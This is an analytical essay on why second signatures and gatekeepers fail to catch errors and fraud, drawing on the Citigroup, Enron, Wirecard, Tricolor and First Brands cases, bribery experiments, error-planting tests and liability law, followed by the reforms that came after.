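In February 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that Citigroup had credited a customer's account with $81 trillion instead of $280 the previous April. The employee who entered the payment missed the error, and so did the one who checked it. A third employee noticed a problem with the bank's account balances about 90 minutes later, and the bank reversed the credit before any money left. The third employee had an advantage over the second, because the balances were separate evidence of the payment's effect.

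### When both officials can profit

In these cases everyone wanted the payment to be right. Four-eyes rules are also commonly recommended against corruption, where the second person may have to resist a colleague who wants the wrong result. If two officials would each accept a bribe 25 percent of the time, and either can veto the deal, the bribe should succeed only about 6 percent of the time, provided they decide independently.

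*Bringing the Four-Eyes-Principle to the Lab* (Schickora, 2011) tested this with 192 participants in Munich. In each round, a player acting as a company could offer up to 12 units of money, which the experimenter tripled before it reached an official. The official could reject the offer, or accept it and then decide whether to do the company a favour. The favour cost the official 4 units, earned the company 16 and took 24 from outsiders, who were either other participants or the charity Doctors without Borders. The neutrally worded instructions did not mention bribery. The same people played together for ten rounds.

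In two versions of the game, one official decided alone, and in the other two, a pair decided together. If the pair disagreed, each learned the other's choice and voted again. If they still disagreed, they could exchange messages for a minute, after which the honest choice took effect unless both wanted the corrupt one.

| Who decided | Share of possible corrupt deals that succeeded |
|---|---|
| One official | 25% |
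| Two officials, each receiving the full bribe | 47% |
| Two officials sharing the bribe | 42% |

Adding a second official with a veto raised the success rate by more than two thirds, although independent decisions would have cut it to a quarter of its original level. In the officials' messages, arguments about profit crowded out arguments about the harm to others, which may explain the increase. An official thinking only of the current round would take the bribe and not return the favour, which cost 4 units. Pairs were better at seeing that returning the favour would keep the company paying and earn them more over ten rounds. They were more likely than single officials to go through with a deal when the bribe was large, but not when it was small.

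The experiment is a fair test of a rule that pairs two people who can both take the bribe. Both officials always got some of the money, so the results are weak evidence about a second signer who gains nothing from the deal. The officials also ran no risk of punishment, whereas in a real office a second official is a potential witness.

Talking may not have done much to corrupt the pairs. *The Effect of Communication on the Usefulness of the Four-Eyes Principle*, a student seminar paper by Horten (2018), compared pairs of officials who could communicate with pairs who could not, and found that communication had no significant effect on the bribe-takers.

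Experimenters got more encouraging results when they put the second person on the other side of the deal, so that two people had to agree before offering a bribe. This made no difference in a single round, but it reduced bribes when the game was repeated. The evidence is mixed and all of it comes from games, but it suggests that an organisation worried about dishonesty should choose a second signer who cannot share in the proceeds, and should change that person often enough that the two signers do not start colluding. Neither step would have helped at Citibank, where nobody was dishonest.

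### How to tell whether a check is live

A second signature works as a check if the signer would notice a real error and stop it. Completed signatures cannot establish this, because they look the same whether or not she would. An organisation can learn more from how often the signer rejects something, how long she takes and how she handles errors planted to test her.

The rejection rate means little without an expected rate to compare it with. Suppose a careful review has found that 2 percent of a company's payment requests contain an error. A checker who looks at 500 requests should see about ten with errors, and if she catches 80 percent of those, she should send back about eight. The chance of her sending back none is about one in 3,000 (0.984 to the power of 500). If she has sent back none, either the requests now contain far fewer errors or she is not catching them.

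Even a checker who never rejects a request may be checking properly. Auditors accept nearly all the accounts they examine, perhaps because they get mistakes corrected before they sign. The company should therefore count corrections as well as refusals. It should also look at what the checker sends back, since someone who knows her manager is watching the rejection rate can reject a few requests over something as minor as a missing date.

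The time spent on each item limits how much checking could have happened. A manager who approves 40 contracts of 30 pages each in ten minutes has spent an average of 15 seconds on each and cannot have read them. But spending longer doesn't prove that the check was good. The second nurses in Sydney spent more than six minutes on an average check and still did almost none of their checks independently.

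Planting errors tests what a checker catches. Airports do this with software that adds images of fictitious weapons to X-rays of real luggage. A company could add false requests to a manager's ordinary work without telling her which ones are false. If she approved one, the company would cancel it before any money moved.

Suppose she catches all 60 planted errors. If she missed 5 percent of such errors on average, the chance of a perfect score would be 0.95 to the power of 60, or about 4.6 percent. The company can therefore say with 95 percent confidence that her miss rate is below about 5 percent. As long as she catches every planted error, dividing 3 by the number planted gives a quick estimate of this upper limit.

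| Result of the test | Miss rate is below (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 10 caught of 10 | 26% |
| 20 caught of 20 | 14% |
| 60 caught of 60 | 4.9% |
| 59 caught of 60 | 7.7% |
| 299 caught of 299 | 1.0% |

If three people share the work and each catches 20 of 20 planted errors, the company can be much less sure of each person than of the group. It would need to test each person on about 60 planted errors to reach the same 5 percent.

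The result also applies only to errors like the ones in the test. *Opioid Room of Horrors* describes a simulation in which hospital staff prepared a drug amid planted errors and hazards. Ninety-five percent drew up the correct volume, but only 55 percent noticed that they had the wrong strength or form of the drug. A test that planted only wrong volumes would have made the same people look almost perfect. They also completed a median of one of the seven steps in the required double check, which the final result alone might not have revealed.

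Planting errors may also change how well the checker catches them. If one request in 1,000 is already wrong and the company plants another ten per 1,000, the checker encounters errors 11 times as often as before. This probably keeps her more alert, which is a good reason to continue. But her score during the test may then overstate how well she would do if the company stopped.

### What planted errors cannot show about a deliberate deceiver

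The 5 percent limit is an average over the kinds of error in the test. Honest mistakes may resemble that mixture, but a fraudster chooses the kind that the checker is worst at finding. Suppose the company plants 60 errors, made up of wrong totals, duplicate invoices and misspelled account names, and the manager catches them all. A dishonest buyer could then submit invoices with correct totals and a genuine account name for work that never took place. The manager might approve every one, a 100 percent miss rate for this fraud that the test would not have revealed.

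Planting more errors of the same kinds would not help. Wirecard's trustee letters matched its books exactly, so an auditor who had caught a thousand mismatched balances would still have found nothing wrong with them. A company testing its checker could instead hire outsiders to invent convincing forgeries, which is a better test because they can look for weaknesses as a fraudster would. Any forgery that gets through reveals a weakness to repair, but if none does, the company has learned only that the checker can catch the forgeries these outsiders thought of in the time they had.

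A planted error also puts no pressure on the person who finds it. The manager in the example loses nothing by rejecting a false request from a stranger. A real fraudulent request might come from the executive who sets her pay, who might also phone to explain why it is urgent. Similarly, a junior nurse who would report a planted error in a simulation might not challenge a senior colleague over a real one on the ward. And if the second signer is taking a share of the money, a perfect score on planted errors shows only that she can recognise a bad payment, a skill that would also help her assist the fraud.

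## Whether misplaced reliance explains these failures

Many of the people who failed to stop the frauds at Enron and Wirecard later said that they had relied on somebody else. That explains a party's failure only if four things are true:

- It could have found the fraud.
- It did not look because it believed that somebody else had.
- It would have looked if it had not believed this.
- Looking would have exposed the fraud.

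### How well this fits the two companies

EY could have written to the bank that supposedly held Wirecard's money, and Enron's directors could have asked to see an approval sheet. Germany's accounting panel, FREP, is a harder case because it could not ask outsiders whether a document was genuine. It might have found gaps in Wirecard's answers, but it probably would not have found proof of fraud.

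Misplaced reliance fits Enron's directors, who expected Andersen to review Fastow's deals, and FREP, which stopped work to wait for KPMG. It fits the SEC badly, because the SEC depended on auditors it had good reason to doubt. According to the Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs, companies restated three filings with the SEC in 1981 and 270 in 2001. In 1998 the SEC's chairman, Arthur Levitt, warned that too many managers, auditors and analysts were taking part in "a game of nods and winks". The SEC probably kept relying on auditors because it lacked the staff to do anything else. Misplaced reliance is also a poor fit for EY, which mostly accepted the word of Wirecard's executives and partners, not the approval of another checker.

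The hardest part of this explanation to establish is what a party would have done without its mistaken belief. The best evidence comes from people who had nobody to rely on, or who stopped relying on others. Once colleagues questioned Enron's audited accounts, bankers at Salomon Smith Barney made their own estimate of its debt, as we would expect if misplaced reliance explained the failures. But the chairman of Enron's Compensation Committee dropped his questions about Fastow's outside income when he received no figures. He seems to have been too polite to insist, and he might have done the same if Enron had had no auditor.

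At Wirecard, checking with the banks directly exposed the fraud when they replied in June 2020. At Enron, Andersen's partners and the bankers who arranged the prepays had already seen and understood much of what was happening but kept quiet, so more checking by the same people would have changed little.

Misplaced reliance therefore explains the failures of FREP, the rating agencies and, in part, Enron's directors much better than it explains those of Andersen or the prepay banks.

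### Reliance as a cause and as a defence

Anyone facing a lawsuit or a parliamentary inquiry has a reason to say "we relied on others", whether or not it is true. Documents written before anyone needed a defence are better evidence. The Finance Committee's October 1999 minutes list Andersen's review among the reasons for approving LJM2. Four months earlier, Duncan had written that Andersen would accept Fastow's venture only if the board approved it.

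These documents show that people cited one another's approval, but not that the approval changed their minds. Companies write minutes partly with future lawsuits in mind, so a list of everyone who reviewed a deal is useful even to a director who didn't care what the reviewers thought.

A party's actions before a collapse can be better evidence of reliance than its explanations afterwards. FREP suspended its examination in October 2019, when it had no collapse to explain, so its reliance on KPMG was real. FREP also said that SoftBank's investment and the short-selling ban made it doubt the *Financial Times*. This is weaker evidence, because FREP told ESMA this after Wirecard had failed, when it had reason to spread the blame.

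Documents can also refute the defence. A Chase banker wrote in 1998 that Enron liked prepays because they hid debt, so that banker cannot have believed that Enron's accounts showed all its debt.

### Who does find fraud

A larger set of cases helps to show whether the parties at Enron and Wirecard were unusual. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009) started with 2,171 shareholder lawsuits filed in the United States from 1996 to 2004. They kept those against large domestic companies, then removed cases that courts had dismissed, that had settled for less than $3 million or that otherwise seemed not to involve fraud by managers. This left 216 cases. For each, they searched about 800 news articles to find out who first brought the problem to light. These are alleged frauds, because courts had not ruled on whether the managers intended to deceive anyone.

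In 152 of the cases, someone other than the company's own board or management exposed the problem.

| Who exposed the fraud | Share of the 152 cases |
|---|---|
| Employees | 17% |
| Short sellers | 14.5% |
| Stock analysts | about 14% |
| Journalists | 13% |
| Regulators of the company's industry | 13% |
| Auditors | 10.5% |
| SEC | 7% |
| Shareholders | 3% |
| Shareholders' lawyers | 3% |
| Banks | none |

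When the researchers gave more weight to cases with larger fines and settlements, the journalists' share rose to 24 percent and the auditors' fell to 7 percent. They credited whoever set the scandal in motion, which for Enron was the Texas edition of the *Wall Street Journal* rather than Sherron Watkins.

The table does not prove that auditors are bad at finding fraud. If an auditor makes a company correct false accounts before publication, nobody sues, so the case never enters the sample. The table also does not prove that banks fail to notice fraud. Dyck and colleagues cite Coffee's argument that banks had neither a duty nor a right to reveal a client's secrets, and add that a suspicious bank may have turned down the business. A bank that does this has checked for itself, but the other gatekeepers learn nothing from it.

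Frauds that nobody found are missing too. In *How pervasive is corporate fraud?*, the same researchers, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2023), later estimated how many there are by using the collapse of Arthur Andersen, which had audited about one in five large US companies. After Enron, journalists, short sellers and new auditors examined Andersen's former clients more closely. The researchers counted only misconduct that had begun before the end of November 2001, so the extra scrutiny could reveal it but could not have prevented it.

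Misconduct came to light about two to three times as often at Andersen's former clients as at other companies, depending on the measure. Dyck and colleagues estimated that in normal times only about a third of corporate frauds come to light, and that about 10 percent of large public companies commit securities fraud in a given year. These estimates assume that Andersen's clients were no more dishonest than other companies. Earlier research supports that assumption, but if Andersen's clients were more dishonest, the true amount of hidden fraud is lower than estimated.

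This experiment is the best general evidence that searching for fraud exposes it. It also comes close to a direct test of misplaced reliance, because Andersen's signature had lost its value and people who might have relied on it checked for themselves. But the scandal also frightened auditors and brought rewards for finding another fraud like Enron's, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of losing the signature from the effect of stronger motives to search.

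### Fees, complicity, deception and hindsight

Coffee argues that gatekeepers failed at Enron because they had more to earn from going along with managers and less to fear. If he is right, auditors who speak up should lose business. Dyck and colleagues found that half of the auditors who exposed a fraud lost the client within the year, or within three months if the fraud came out late in the year. When someone else exposed the fraud, 14 to 15 percent of auditors lost the client. The difference is large, but the comparison includes only 16 auditors who exposed a fraud (10.5 percent of 152 cases).

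Coffee's account also predicts that auditors will find more fraud when they have more to fear. Their share of detected frauds rose from 6 percent before the Enron and WorldCom scandals to 24 percent afterwards. But a new auditing standard in October 2002 also gave them more responsibility for detecting fraud. Auditors may have searched harder because they were afraid, or because they could no longer assume that detecting fraud was someone else's job.

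Fees cannot fully explain these failures, because parties without them also failed. The Senate staff thought the rating agencies were free of the conflict that affected Wall Street's analysts, though the agencies did collect fees from the companies they rated. FREP and BaFin are clearer cases, because neither was trying to sell Wirecard anything, and both still waited for others to investigate the partner business.

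If gatekeepers knowingly took part in the deception, their private messages should show signs of it, as they did at Enron. Chase's emails about hiding debt are hard to interpret as anything else, and Andersen's partners discussed doubts that they did not pass on to the Audit Committee. In the Wirecard case, neither Rödl & Partner nor ESMA reported anything similar about EY, FREP or BaFin.

Skilled deception was probably not the main cause of these failures, because it should have fooled careful people too. KPMG did not accept the forged bank confirmations that reached EY in March 2020. Skilled forgery explains why a weak check failed at Wirecard, but not why EY accepted weak checks for years.

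The argument from hindsight is stronger than it first sounds, because most companies with odd-looking accounts can be honest. Imagine 1,000 large companies, 100 of them committing some kind of fraud, in line with the 2023 estimate. Suppose the accounts look odd at half of the fraudulent companies and a tenth of the honest ones. An investigator looking for odd accounts would find 50 fraudulent companies and 90 honest ones, so nearly two thirds of the suspects would be innocent. Frauds that destroy a company are much rarer. If there were only two among the 1,000, and one of them looked odd, about 100 other companies would look just as odd.

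Even a one percent chance of another Wirecard easily justifies a letter to a bank, though it doesn't justify accusing anyone. The gatekeepers also had worries at the time, so they cannot blame hindsight. EY sent investigators to look for PayEasy in 2015, and ten months before Enron went bankrupt, 14 Andersen partners debated whether to keep it as a client.

### What the outsiders did differently

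James Chanos and the research firm Off Wall Street had little more information than Enron's other critics and admirers, but they gave no weight to approval by Andersen or the board. Bethany McLean, a reporter at *Fortune*, did much the same in March 2001. She asked how Enron made its money and found that even people who followed the company for a living struggled to explain it. She did not accuse anyone of fraud, but her article was valuable because she reported that she had not received a clear answer, whereas the rating agencies had not challenged a similar non-answer.

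The *Financial Times* went further at Wirecard, because it obtained evidence that the company did not control. According to Mollers, Dan McCrum and Paul Murphy published more than sixteen articles over five years, with help from whistle-blowers inside the company. One was Pav Gill, a lawyer in Wirecard's Singapore office who had pushed for an investigation of suspected forgery there. After he left, he gave internal documents to the newspaper. Its reporters also looked into a Wirecard partner's supposed customers and found that several had closed down.

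Gill's choice to go to a newspaper made a difference, because the newspaper had no earlier approval to defend and would gain readers if the story was true. Watkins's warning at Enron ended up with a law firm that had worked on the deals, and the warning from EY India led to an investigation for Wirecard's own management board.

Most employees have much more to lose. In the 216-case study, 82 percent of the whistle-blowing employees who gave their names said the company had fired them, forced them out or significantly changed their duties. Money can make up for some of this. In health care, where US law often lets people who report fraud against the government keep 15 to 30 percent of what it recovers, employees exposed 41 percent of the frauds, compared with 14 percent in other industries.

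Outsiders also make mistakes, and some cheat. Mollers recounts that in 2008, people connected with the investors' association SdK made accusations about Wirecard's accounts without disclosing that they had bet against its shares, and courts later convicted some of them of market manipulation. The Zatarra report, an anonymous 100-page attack on Wirecard from 2016, got some facts wrong. A German fund manager reading the *Financial Times* in 2019 therefore had reason to be cautious.

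But caution should have led investors to check the newspaper's claims, and many dismissed them instead. An analyst at Commerzbank, one of Wirecard's lenders, treated the reports as fake news. In mid-May 2020, after KPMG had said it could not verify the partner revenue, she still valued the shares at more than twice their market price. Mollers calls the company an "information monopolist" because everyone else depended on facts it supplied. The description fits Wirecard's accounts, but by mid-May KPMG's report was also public and free to read.

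### Tricolor: the same loans on several lists

Two American companies that failed in September 2025 offer a newer test. Tricolor, based in Texas, sold used cars to people with poor credit and lent them the money. It then used these loans as collateral to borrow from banks, or bundled the loans into bonds.

Prosecutors say Tricolor double-pledged loans, meaning it pledged the same loans to more than one lender. By August 2025 it had pledged about $2.2 billion of collateral but had only about $1.4 billion, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, in *CEO, CFO, COO Charged In Connection With Billion-Dollar Collapse Of Tricolor Auto*. Bond investors had put in more than $1.9 billion since 2020, and Tricolor had assured them nobody else had a claim on the loans, according to the SEC's *Daniel Chu; Jerome Kollar; Ameryn Seibold* (2026).

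Double-pledging can deceive lenders who do their own checks properly. Suppose a company has 1,000 car loans and gives each of two lenders a list of 600. At least 200 loans must be on both lists. Each lender could telephone all 600 borrowers on its list and confirm that every loan is real, but neither would discover the fraud unless somebody compared the lists. The problem is a mandate gap, because nobody has the job of comparing them, and it arises even though neither lender has relied on the other.

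Other parts of the alleged scheme were easier for a single lender to catch. *SEC accuses Tricolor executives of hiding $800 million collateral hole* (Romero, 2026) describes loans that borrowers had stopped repaying and loans on cars with invented identification numbers. Tricolor's executives allegedly altered the monthly reports to hide the bad loans. A regular buyer of the bonds later told the SEC that it would have refused double-pledged loans. The buyer cared about double-pledging, but it is unclear from this statement whether it had tried to check for it.

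On a secretly recorded call in August 2025, Tricolor's founder, Daniel Chu, allegedly discussed how to explain discrepancies that lenders had found. He said that if a lender sent an auditor who told Tricolor to "pull this up on your screen", that "would be a problem". If prosecutors are right about the rest, his remark is unusually direct evidence that such a check would have exposed the fraud. The lenders pressed for answers that summer, and Tricolor filed for bankruptcy on 10 September.

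On another call, Chu and others discussed blaming the banks for ignoring red flags and using that threat to get a better settlement. Chu thought a comparison with Enron would frighten the banks. A borrower can therefore benefit from accusing its banks of failing to check, just as a gatekeeper can benefit from saying it relied on others.

Investment Executive's *SEC charges trio of Tricolor execs* reported that Tricolor's former finance chief, chief operating officer and a finance executive have pleaded guilty. The charges against Chu, Tricolor's founder, remain unproven. In August 2026 a judge refused to dismiss the most serious one, according to Law360's *Tricolor Founder Can't Ax 'Infrequently Charged' Lead Count*.

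### First Brands: invoices on a spreadsheet

First Brands sold car parts such as brakes and filters. When it filed for bankruptcy on 28 September 2025, it had $12 million in its corporate bank accounts and more than $9 billion of liabilities. It had raised much of its money through factoring, in which a financier pays a company for invoices that its customers have not yet paid. In *First Brands Executives Charged With Multibillion-Dollar Fraud*, the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, alleges that employees invented some invoices, inflated others and sold or pledged some more than once. The company also allegedly hid debts in entities owned by its founder, Patrick James.

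A court-appointed examiner reported in April 2026 that First Brands had sent several financiers spreadsheets of falsified invoice data. According to Global Trade Review's *Weaknesses in US factoring programmes “critical” to First Brands alleged fraud*, one of them, Katsumi Global, sold some of the invoices to the bank ING. If ING relied on Katsumi's checks and Katsumi relied on the spreadsheet, ING was relying indirectly on First Brands' own data. A financier could have asked First Brands' customers whether they owed the money, much as an auditor writes to a bank to confirm a company's balance.

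First Brands also had a chance to hide what was happening because payments passed through it. Like Wirecard, it stood between the people who needed the evidence and the people who had it. Octus' *Factoring Creditor Raistone Capital Seeks Examiner Appointment in First Brands Bankruptcy* describes a court motion in which Raistone said First Brands had collected about $1.9 billion on invoices that belonged to Raistone and other financiers and had not passed the money on.

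Conflict of interest may explain part of this case. Bloomberg Law's *Bankruptcy Report Details First Brands Accounting, Audits* (2026) reports that the examiner found First Brands chose its auditor, BDO, so that it could "do what we want". This finding about the company's motive is not evidence of how BDO behaved, and the examiner said he needed to investigate the audits further.

Funds managed by Black Diamond Capital Management, which own some of First Brands' debt, sued BDO two days after the examiner's report. The funds say they relied on BDO's audits, according to Bloomberg Tax's *First Brands Creditor Sues Auditor BDO Over Missed Red Flags* (2026). Accounting Today's *First Brands creditor sues auditor BDO over missed red flags* reported that they also argue a proper audit would have detected red flags, and that BDO replied that the lawsuit lacks merit. The funds' claim that they relied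 on the audits has the same weakness as the defences at Enron, because they made it after the collapse and stand to gain if a court believes it.

There is better evidence that asking questions could stop the alleged fraud. In 2025 First Brands tried to refinance its debt or find a buyer. Prosecutors say these efforts failed when the company could not supply the financial information that prospective lenders and buyers wanted before putting in new money.

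The facts remain in dispute. One former executive, Peter Andrew Brumbergs, has pleaded guilty and is helping prosecutors. Patrick James and his brother Edward pleaded not guilty in February 2026. Truck Parts & Service's *Court-appointed examiner reveals findings in First Brands bankruptcy* reports that Patrick James's lawyers called the examiner's report unfair.

In June the judge refused to raise the examiner's $7 million budget, according to Bloomberg Law's *First Brand Examiner Loses Bid for More Funds in Fraud Probe* (2026). In August he rejected the company's plan to pay some creditors from future lawsuits and ordered the company liquidated, Law360's *First Brands Judge Rejects Ch. 11 Plan, Turns Case To Ch. 7* reported. The examiner may therefore never establish what each lender believed the others had checked. Black Diamond's lawsuit could reveal more about at least one lender, since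 BDO has good reason to ask what the funds read before they bought the debt.

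## Who is liable when every checker relied on another

Black Diamond's funds cite reliance as a reason BDO should pay them. Gatekeepers more often cite it in their own defence. If courts always accepted this defence, each gatekeeper could blame the next, and investors could sue only the company, which is usually bankrupt by then. But if courts never accepted it, nobody could safely rely on an audit. Lawmakers and judges have set different limits on the defence, and those limits affect how much a gatekeeper gains by checking for itself.

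### Delaware's protection for directors

Many large American companies are Delaware corporations. Section 141(e) of Delaware's *General Corporation Law* fully protects their directors when they rely in good faith on the company's records, or on reports and statements from its officers, employees or board committees. Directors can also rely on an outside expert if they reasonably believe the matter is within the expert's competence and the expert was chosen with reasonable care. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Experts and the Defense of Reliance in Delaware Corporate Law* (2018) calls good faith the most important and trickiest of these conditions.

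Enron was an Oregon corporation, so this statute did not cover its directors, but their conduct helps test the statute's limits. Under it, they could have relied on Andersen about the accounting, but they would have had a weaker case for relying on the firm to judge whether Fastow's deals made business sense, which is outside an auditor's expertise. They also took Vinson & Elkins's silence about the LJM2 memorandum as reassurance, but silence is not a report or statement of the kind the statute lets directors rely on.

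As worded, the statute requires less of directors who rely on the company's own managers, because its conditions about competence and careful selection apply only to outsiders. Directors could hardly work without relying on managers, but managers are also the people best placed to hide a fraud.

The rule gives directors a good reason to hire a qualified expert and get the opinion in writing, but less reason to ask what the expert checked, because an awkward answer could make it harder to claim good faith. Peter Atkins, a lawyer at Skadden, argues instead in *Reliance by Directors* (2014) that the statute, as courts apply it, protects conscientious directors too little. If he is right, the law also does too little to reward directors for being careful.

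### WorldCom: red flags and audited accounts

WorldCom, an American telephone company, disclosed in 2002 that it had misreported billions of dollars of expenses. Andersen had audited its accounts, and banks had underwritten its bonds in 2000 and 2001, meaning they handled the sale to investors. Under Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, underwriters are liable for false statements in the offering documents unless they can prove a defence.

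Underwriters must show that they investigated any statements no expert has certified and reasonably believed them. For audited accounts, they don't need to investigate and must show only that they believed the accounts and had no reasonable ground to doubt them. The banks argued that Andersen's unqualified opinions were therefore enough.

Judge Denise Cote rejected this argument in *In Re WorldCom, Inc. Securities Litigation* (2004). She accepted that underwriters can normally rely on an audit, but held that they cannot do so blindly once there is a red flag. One possible red flag was that WorldCom publicly reported spending a much smaller share of its revenue on carrying calls than its closest competitors, AT&T and Sprint. The banks replied that nobody else had called the gap a sign of fraud, so they were partly relying on other people's silence. Cote held that a jury could still find that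 the banks should have used their own expertise and asked about the gap.

Cote also held that Andersen's "comfort letters" about unaudited quarterly figures did not count as audits, so the banks had to investigate those figures themselves. She left a jury to decide whether the spending gap was a red flag, but the banks settled before trial. JPMorgan alone paid $2 billion.

Cote discusses an earlier case that gives some idea of what underwriters should do about a red flag. The underwriters of Toolworks, a software company, found a memorandum showing that someone had backdated a contract. They demanded an explanation from the auditor, obtained written confirmations of specific contracts and asked other accounting firms about the accounting method. The court accepted their defence on this point, but said it would have failed if they had done nothing after finding the memorandum.

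Underwriters complain that they no longer have time for such work. They once had weeks to investigate, but large companies can now choose an underwriter and sell bonds within hours. The SEC answered that underwriters could study likely clients in advance, and that nobody forces them to go ahead with a sale. This is true, but a bank that insists on more time may lose the business to one that does not.

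### Centro: directors have to read the accounts

The WorldCom banks had a possible warning, but in the Federal Court of Australia's *Australian Securities and Investments Commission v Healey* (2011), Justice John Middleton held directors liable even though they had no reason to distrust the people they relied on.

The case concerned Centro, a property group. Its main company's 2007 accounts listed about A$1.5 billion of short-term debt as long-term and left out guarantees of about US$1.75 billion that the company had given after the financial year ended. Centro's accounting staff, its auditor PwC and all seven directors missed these errors.

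Middleton described the directors as intelligent, experienced and conscientious. They knew, or should have known, about the debts and guarantees, and they understood enough accounting that they would have questioned the accounts if they had read them attentively. He did not expect them to repeat the audit or master every accounting standard. They could leave the preparation of the accounts to others, but they had to consider for themselves whether to approve them.

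The directors answered that the experts had missed the errors too. Middleton was not persuaded, because all the directors had failed in the same way (a common-cause failure), by relying entirely on the company's processes and advisers.

The directors' punishment was mild. The court decided that the embarrassment and damage to their reputations were punishment enough, according to *For Directors, A Wake-Up Call from Down Under* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2011).

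The Centro rule works best when directors already have the information to spot an error. Enron's Finance Committee would have done badly under it, because the corporate secretary had noted that the first Raptor transferred no economic risk. But Wirecard's supervisory board could have read every line of the accounts without discovering that the trustee's letters were false.

JWS's *The Centro decision* suggests that the outcome might have been different if the board had discussed the debts and decided to call them long-term because managers promised to refinance them. The accounts would have been just as wrong, but the directors' reliance on managers would have been easier to defend. The rule therefore encourages boards to discuss difficult questions and keep a record, though it may also encourage them to write minutes that make a short discussion sound thorough.

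### Answering for another auditor's work

When a company has subsidiaries in several countries, different firms may audit them. Under the international auditing standard ISA 600, the group's auditor is responsible for its opinion on the whole group, even where other firms did some of the work, and it normally cannot mention those firms in its report. American rules allow the group's auditor to divide responsibility with another firm instead, if it discloses how much of the accounts that firm audited.

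Parmalat, an Italian dairy company, collapsed in 2003. Deloitte audited the group, while Grant Thornton audited a subsidiary that supposedly had €3.95 billion at Bank of America. The letter confirming the balance was forged. A group auditor that cannot blame another firm for a mistake of that size has a strong reason to ask how that firm confirmed the balance.

But the rule cannot make auditors act on what they learn. A partner at EY India gave EY's German auditors a serious warning about Wirecard, and they still issued an unqualified opinion.

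### When it pays not to look

If courts counted only the red flags a gatekeeper had seen, gatekeepers could best avoid liability by not looking for any. Some American fraud suits come close to this rule, because investors must prove intent or recklessness. But courts in these suits also count a danger so obvious that the defendant must have known of it. PLANSPONSOR reported Cote's view that WorldCom's investors had presented evidence of "willful blindness" by Andersen.

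Suppose a bank is about to sell bonds for a company that has a 2 percent chance of being fraudulent. Reading the accounts closely costs the bank 2 and reveals a red flag at half of fraudulent companies and a tenth of honest ones, or 10.8 percent of companies overall. Investigating a red flag costs 50 and always shows whether the company is fraudulent, so reading the accounts and investigating any red flag costs an average of 7.4 (2 + 0.108 × 50). A bank that is liable for a missed fraud pays 1,000.

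| The bank is liable for | Expected cost if it does not read | Expected cost if it reads and follows up |
|---|---|---|
| Frauds with red flags it saw | 0 | 7.4 |
| Frauds with red flags it saw or should have seen | 10 | 7.4 |
| Every fraud it missed | 20 | 17.4 |

Under the first rule, the bank saves money by not reading. Under the second, which resembles the WorldCom ruling, it reads.

The third rule is strict liability, under which the bank pays however careful it was. This gives the bank the same incentive to read and also a reason to look for frauds without red flags. Suppose a letter to the company's own bank costs 6 and would expose all such frauds. The letter saves 10 under strict liability and nothing under the second rule.

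The Centro rule is closer to a penalty for skipping a check, because directors breach their duty by failing to read the accounts. But a regulator is unlikely to find out that they didn't read them unless the accounts turn out to be wrong.

### What the reforms fixed

After Enron and Wirecard, lawmakers mostly changed who does the checking and who pays the checkers. The table sorts the main changes in the US Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 and Germany's Financial Market Integrity Strengthening Act of 2021 by the problem each addresses.

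| Fault | United States, 2002 | Germany, 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| The auditor also sells advice to the company | Bans many kinds of consulting for audit clients | Bans more tax and valuation work for audit clients |
| The auditor is too close to managers | The board's audit committee hires and dismisses the auditor | Companies must change auditors after ten years |
| Auditors escape outside inspection | New board to inspect and punish auditors | Little change |
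| Supervisors leave work to each other | Little change | BaFin alone examines accounts, with stronger powers |
| Careless auditors pay little | Little change | Higher limits on damages |

*The Enron Collapse* (Jickling, Jackson and colleagues, 2003) also lists a requirement that the SEC review companies' reports more often, and rules to reduce stock analysts' conflicts of interest. Many of these changes address problems at Enron, including Andersen's consulting fees and the annual reports that the SEC did not review. But nothing on the list would have made Andersen or the board responsible for asking whether Fastow's deals made business sense.

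The Act's benefits are hard to isolate because auditors also had a new standard and more to fear after the scandals. Its costs are easier to measure. In *The Effect of SOX Section 404* (2010), Peter Iliev compared small companies just above and below the size at which managers had to report on their internal controls. The requirement roughly doubled audit fees and made reported earnings more cautious, but on balance it reduced the companies' market value.

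The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, the American audit inspector, has come under pressure. In 2025 the House of Representatives voted to abolish it and give its work to the SEC, but the Senate dropped the provision. The board's budget was cut for 2026, and that January the SEC appointed a new chair and several new members. Moving inspections to the SEC would not necessarily weaken them, but before 2002 the SEC was already short of staff and relied on auditors whom nobody was inspecting closely.

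The German law ended the division of work between FREP and BaFin at the start of 2022. BaFin can no longer leave suspected accounting fraud to FREP, and it can now question outsiders and search premises in accounting examinations. The change closes the clearest mandate gap in the Wirecard case. But the law would not have prevented BaFin's short-selling ban, which BaFin imposed on its own authority.

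Bruegel's *The Wirecard debacle calls for a rethink* argued for moving supervision of auditors and accounts to the European level. It argued that German authorities had wanted to protect a national champion, and that merging two German bodies does not remove that motive. A European supervisor would have less reason to favour a German company, but might also know less about the company.

Mandatory rotation every ten years might have done little at Wirecard. EY gave unqualified opinions on the accounts for 2009 to 2018, so a ten-year limit would have brought in a new auditor only for the 2019 accounts, which EY refused to certify. A new auditor could still have helped, because it would have had no earlier opinions to defend, but a shorter limit would have brought one in sooner.

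The changes to damages matter because they make it riskier for an auditor to defend itself by saying it did not look. Under the old law, an auditor of a listed company owed the company at most €4 million per audit for negligence, and only intent removed the limit. An auditor therefore faced much less liability if it had failed to look than if it had looked and understood what it saw. The limit is now €16 million, and it no longer applies to gross negligence.

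### What EY has paid so far

In April 2023 Germany's audit regulator fined EY €500,000 and barred it for two years from taking on new audits of listed companies and other public-interest companies. It also fined five individual auditors. The fine was small for a firm of EY's size. The ban was the heavier penalty, though it let EY keep its existing clients.

Wirecard's shareholders have few other ways to recover their losses. The criminal trial will not decide what EY owes them. About 50,000 shareholders filed claims in the insolvency, according to Deloitte Legal's *Federal Court of Justice leaves Wirecard-shareholders out in the cold* (2025). SZA (2025), the law firm that represented Wirecard's insolvency administrator, Michael Jaffé, reported that the Federal Court of Justice ruled on 13 November 2025 that their claims for damages did not rank equally with those of ordinary creditors. MOZ's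 *Wirecard-Prozess in München* (2026) reported that the shareholders would probably receive nothing.

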